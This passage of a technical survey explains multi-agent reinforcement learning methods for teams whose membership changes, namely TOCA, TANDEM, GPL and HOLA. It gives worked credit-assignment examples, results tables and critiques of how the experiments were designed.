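1. The average of all four returns is 6.5.
2. Covering averages 7, so its action effect is +0.5.
3. Replacement averages 4, so its turnover effect is −2.5.
4. These three parts add up to 4.5, but the return is 6, so the interaction is +1.5.
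5. The agent's credit is the action effect plus the interaction, or +2.

A critic that did not account for the event would compare 6 with the average of 6.5 and give the agent −0.5, even though covering was the better choice.

Over many episodes, however, both kinds of credit lead to the same policy, because covering averages +0.5 and staying averages −0.5 with both. Thakur and Singhal prove that subtracting the turnover effect leaves the expected update unchanged. Subtracting it does reduce noise, and in the example the average squared credit falls from 8.75 to 2.5.

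The same calculation casts doubt on whether the credit needs to include the interaction. The action effect already includes the benefit of preparing for turnover, averaged over the events, although Thakur and Singhal argue that agents would not learn to prepare without the interaction. If the critic were exact and agents chose their actions before they knew about the event, dropping the interaction would leave the average credit unchanged and reduce the noise further, to 0.25. Any harm from dropping it must come from errors in the learned estimates or from other approximations in training.

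### What the TOCA experiments found

Thakur and Singhal compared TOCA with MAPPO, which adds a central critic to PPO, and with a version of MAPPO whose critic also receives the event token. They tested the methods on an artificial diagnostic task, where the effects of actions and turnover are known, and on Dynamic Spread, where four agents cover landmarks while weak agents replace strong ones. In Dynamic Spread, they halved the interaction's normal weight in TOCA to limit noise. They ran each method with five seeds.

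| Method | Diagnostic task | Dynamic Spread, average | Dynamic Spread, most replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 319.4 | −32.2 | −39.3 |
| MAPPO with event token | 319.4 | −32.1 | −39.2 |
| TOCA | 341.4 | −32.1 | −38.3 |
| TOCA without interaction | 299.4 | −32.4 | −41.4 |
| TOCA without centring | 374.1 | not reported | not reported |

The event token alone made almost no difference. Splitting the return helped on the diagnostic task. Removing the interaction reduced performance, regardless of what the exact calculation suggests.

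*Centring* is a training penalty that pushes the averages of $q_A$, $q_E$ and $q_{AE}$ towards zero, so that each part keeps its meaning. TOCA earned the highest return without it. Thakur and Singhal still recommend centring because it made the interaction estimates and the credit around replacements more accurate. But it increased the error in the action effect from 0.7 to 3.5 and in the turnover effect from 0.9 to 2.8. A designer who mainly wants a high return should try both versions.

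In Dynamic Spread, TOCA's average lead over MAPPO with the event token was only 0.03, far less than the reported uncertainty of about 0.7. A paired comparison over 40 test conditions gives a lead of 0.8, and it is unclear why the two figures differ so much. Thakur and Singhal describe the result as a trend rather than a decisive win. They also chose the half weight partly for its return at high replacement rates, which favours TOCA in the last column.

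A simple greedy policy scored −28.6 at the highest replacement rate, well above all the trained teams. If Thakur and Singhal scored it the same way as the trained teams, those teams had not yet learned to play the game well, and the small differences between them matter little.

TOCA assumes that agents' actions do not cause agents to leave or join. That assumption would fail in Dungeon Escape, where the agent that kills the dragon causes its own departure. Subtracting the effect of that departure could remove credit the agent deserves.

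### TANDEM's two views of the same situation

A central critic can cause a different problem, because it uses information that agents won't have after training. In the wildfire game, an agent cannot observe how much suppressant its teammates have left. The critic has that information, so it may reward the agent for joining an attack only when its teammates are well supplied, a rule the agent cannot follow on its own.

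TANDEM, which Saleh Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2026, trains one critic to judge each action from both points of view:

1. The critic estimates the team's future reward from the full state.
2. It makes another estimate for each agent, with the information that agent lacks masked out.
3. Each estimate gives an advantage, $A^G$ for the full state and $A^W$ for the agent's own view.
4. If the two advantages have the same sign, the agent learns from $A^W$.
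5. If the signs differ, the agent learns from a mixture that leans towards $A^G$ as the disagreement grows.
6. Training pushes both estimates towards the same target, calculated from the full state.

The mixture is

$$A = \chi A^G + (1-\chi)A^W, \qquad \chi = \tanh\left(\frac{\max(0,\,-A^G A^W)}{m}\right)$$

where $m$ measures how much the product $A^G A^W$ typically varies within the batch. Suppose a firefighter attacks a large fire, and its own view gives an advantage of +1. The full state reveals that its teammates are out of suppressant and gives −2. If $m$ is 2, then $\chi$ is 0.76 and the mixed advantage is about −1.3, so training discourages the attack. If the full state had given +3, the firefighter would simply have learned from +1.

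Saleh Abadi and colleagues compared TANDEM with six other methods in nine setups. Only the wildfire setups had firefighters leaving to refill and coming back. Each game had three firefighters. In the two open versions, new fires could ignite and spread, and they did so at different rates. These are the average returns over 100 test episodes:

| Method | Closed | Open | More open |
|---|---|---|---|
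| TANDEM | 48.0 | 290.1 | 306.6 |
| TANDEM, always full state | 48.0 | 288.0 | 298.0 |
| TANDEM, always own view | 48.0 | 272.6 | 309.8 |
| MAPPO | 42.4 | 251.5 | 315.3 |
| COMA | 19.7 | 284.5 | 290.5 |
| MADDPG | −13.4 | 181.8 | 202.5 |
| VDN | −20.3 | 79.2 | 41.6 |
| MAVEN | −9.8 | 40.5 | −60.0 |
| QMIX | −23.8 | −60.0 | −60.0 |

The returns are higher in the open games partly because there are more fires to put out, so they should be compared only within a column.

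TANDEM had the highest return of the seven methods in eight of the nine setups, but its switching between views contributed little in the wildfire games. In the open game, always using the full state instead of switching scored 288.0, which is 36.5 points above MAPPO, while TANDEM scored 38.6 points above MAPPO. Most of TANDEM's lead therefore comes from something other than switching, probably its attention critic, since COMA had a similar critic and came close to TANDEM. Saleh Abadi and colleagues leave a comparison with matched critics to future work. In a larger exploration game where no agents left or joined, always using the full state scored 9.1 and TANDEM scored 6.9.

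The results for QMIX need particular caution. A score of −60 means the team let every fire burn out. QMIX, VDN and MAVEN were still choosing more than half of their actions at random when training ended, because the schedule for reducing exploration was twice as long as the training. Longer training might change their ranking considerably.

All of these results come from one training seed per method, so they don't show how much results vary between seeds. TANDEM's critic accepts any number of agents, but each agent's own network receives an identity list with only three places, so the list can't include a fourth firefighter.

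### Teammates with unfamiliar policies

In MA-POCA, TOCA and TANDEM, newcomers learn together with the rest of the team. A robot from another manufacturer may behave quite differently. Rahman and colleagues' 2020 work on *open ad hoc teamwork* deals with such newcomers by training a single agent, the *learner*, to cooperate with them. Their method, Graph-based Policy Learning (GPL), has four steps:

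1. A network with memory summarises each teammate's behaviour as a list of numbers, its *type*.
2. Another network uses the types to predict what each teammate will do next.
3. A value network scores combinations of actions by adding up a term for each agent and a term for each pair of agents.
4. The learner averages these scores over its teammates' likely actions and takes the action with the highest average.

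Suppose the learner and a teammate should split up in front of a pursuer. Going in different directions is worth 10 and going the same way is worth 2. If the teammate has an 80% chance of going left, going left is worth 3.6 to the learner and going right is worth 8.4, so the learner goes right. QMIX cannot represent this choice exactly.

Summing individual and pairwise terms keeps the calculation manageable. Five agents with five actions each have 3,125 joint actions, but only 25 individual terms and 250 pairwise ones. The networks use the same weights for every agent, so the team can grow or shrink.

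Rahman and colleagues tested GPL in three games. It earned higher returns than the alternatives in most of them and also performed better at new team sizes. GPL assumes that the learner can observe everything and that a teammate's type stays the same from entry to exit. *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* later relaxed the first assumption. A newcomer is still hard to predict at first because the learner has seen little of its behaviour.

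### Robot teams with changing members

In *Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) train robots to work with unfamiliar partners while the team changes. In their task, drones or four-legged robots chase targets twice as fast as they are.

The HOLA method first trains a varied population of policies, then measures how well different groups of them work together at different team sizes. New policies train most often with the partners that cooperate worst, then join the population. Team membership can also change within a training episode.

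Li and colleagues tested HOLA under two protocols. The *fixed team protocol* keeps three pursuers throughout the episode, and the *open team protocol* lets pursuers join and leave. Both use unfamiliar partners and new obstacle layouts. Li and colleagues say that comparing the two isolates the effect of a changing team size.

The published results do not support that claim. In new layouts, HOLA succeeded in 44% of fixed-team episodes and had a capture rate of about 85% with open teams. These figures don't show that a changing team makes the task easier, because the training and test layouts also differed. The fixed-team tests had three or four randomly placed obstacles, and the open-team tests had three. The success measures may not be equivalent, and Li and colleagues don't give the range of team sizes in the open tests. A clean comparison would use the same partners, layouts and success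 measure, and change only whether pursuers join or leave.

Comparing methods within one protocol is more informative. With open teams of four-legged robots, HOLA's capture rate was 57% in familiar layouts and 63% in new ones, about 6 to 10 percentage points above MAPPO. With open teams of drones, HOLA captured more targets and had fewer collisions than self-play, in which agents train with copies of themselves. Its advantage was much smaller with fixed teams in new layouts, where HOLA's 44% and the next-best method's 43% differed by two episodes out of 150.

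HOLA's training varies both the partners and the team size, so these results do not show how much the turnover itself contributed. Li and colleagues also ran the policies on real robots without retraining, but a central computer tracked the robots with cameras and sent them commands. Robots that depend on their own sensors might respond later to a newcomer.

### When to train on turnover

Training on turnover makes most sense when designers know roughly which changes to expect and can simulate them. It is particularly useful for departures, because agents can practise taking over a lost teammate's work. Observation dropout doesn't give them this practice, since a hidden teammate keeps doing its job. Turnover training is also the better choice when the agents' own actions cause departures, or when replacements differ in ability.

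Test-time dropout is more useful when there may be more entities than designers can practically simulate. It can also be combined with training on turnover. FlickerFusion already trains with one arrival of each entity type per episode, and an agent trained with MA-POCA could also hide excess entities from its observation. None of the turnover methods described here has been compared with dropout, so it is unknown which helps more.

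The rate of turnover in training also affects what agents learn. Suppose an agent can stay close enough to cover for a teammate. This lowers the team's score by 1 point per episode but saves 20 points if the teammate leaves, so it raises the average score only if teammates leave in more than 5% of episodes. A team that trains with departures in half of its episodes will learn to stay close even if departures are rare in practice. Designers can train with frequent departures at first, so that agents learn how to respond, then reduce them to a realistic rate.

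The timing and number of changes should also vary, and some episodes should have none, so that agents don't learn to rely on a fixed schedule.

Few of these methods have faced more turnover than they trained on:

| Study | Turnover in training | Tests beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Agents disappear or create others | None |
| Thakur and Singhal | Replacement rates of 0.1 and 0.2, always four agents | A rate of 0.3, still with four agents |
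| Saleh Abadi and colleagues | Three firefighters leave and return | New worlds with the same settings |
| Rahman and colleagues | Up to three agents, who enter and leave | Up to five agents |
| Li and colleagues | Team membership varies | New partners and layouts, but no stated increase in team size |

Only Rahman and colleagues clearly test agents joining and leaving during an episode together with more agents than in training, and they control a single learner. Designers of a jointly trained team would have to run that test themselves. They could train a team of four with at most one departure or arrival per episode, then test it with two departures close together and, separately, with two arrivals that bring the team to six.
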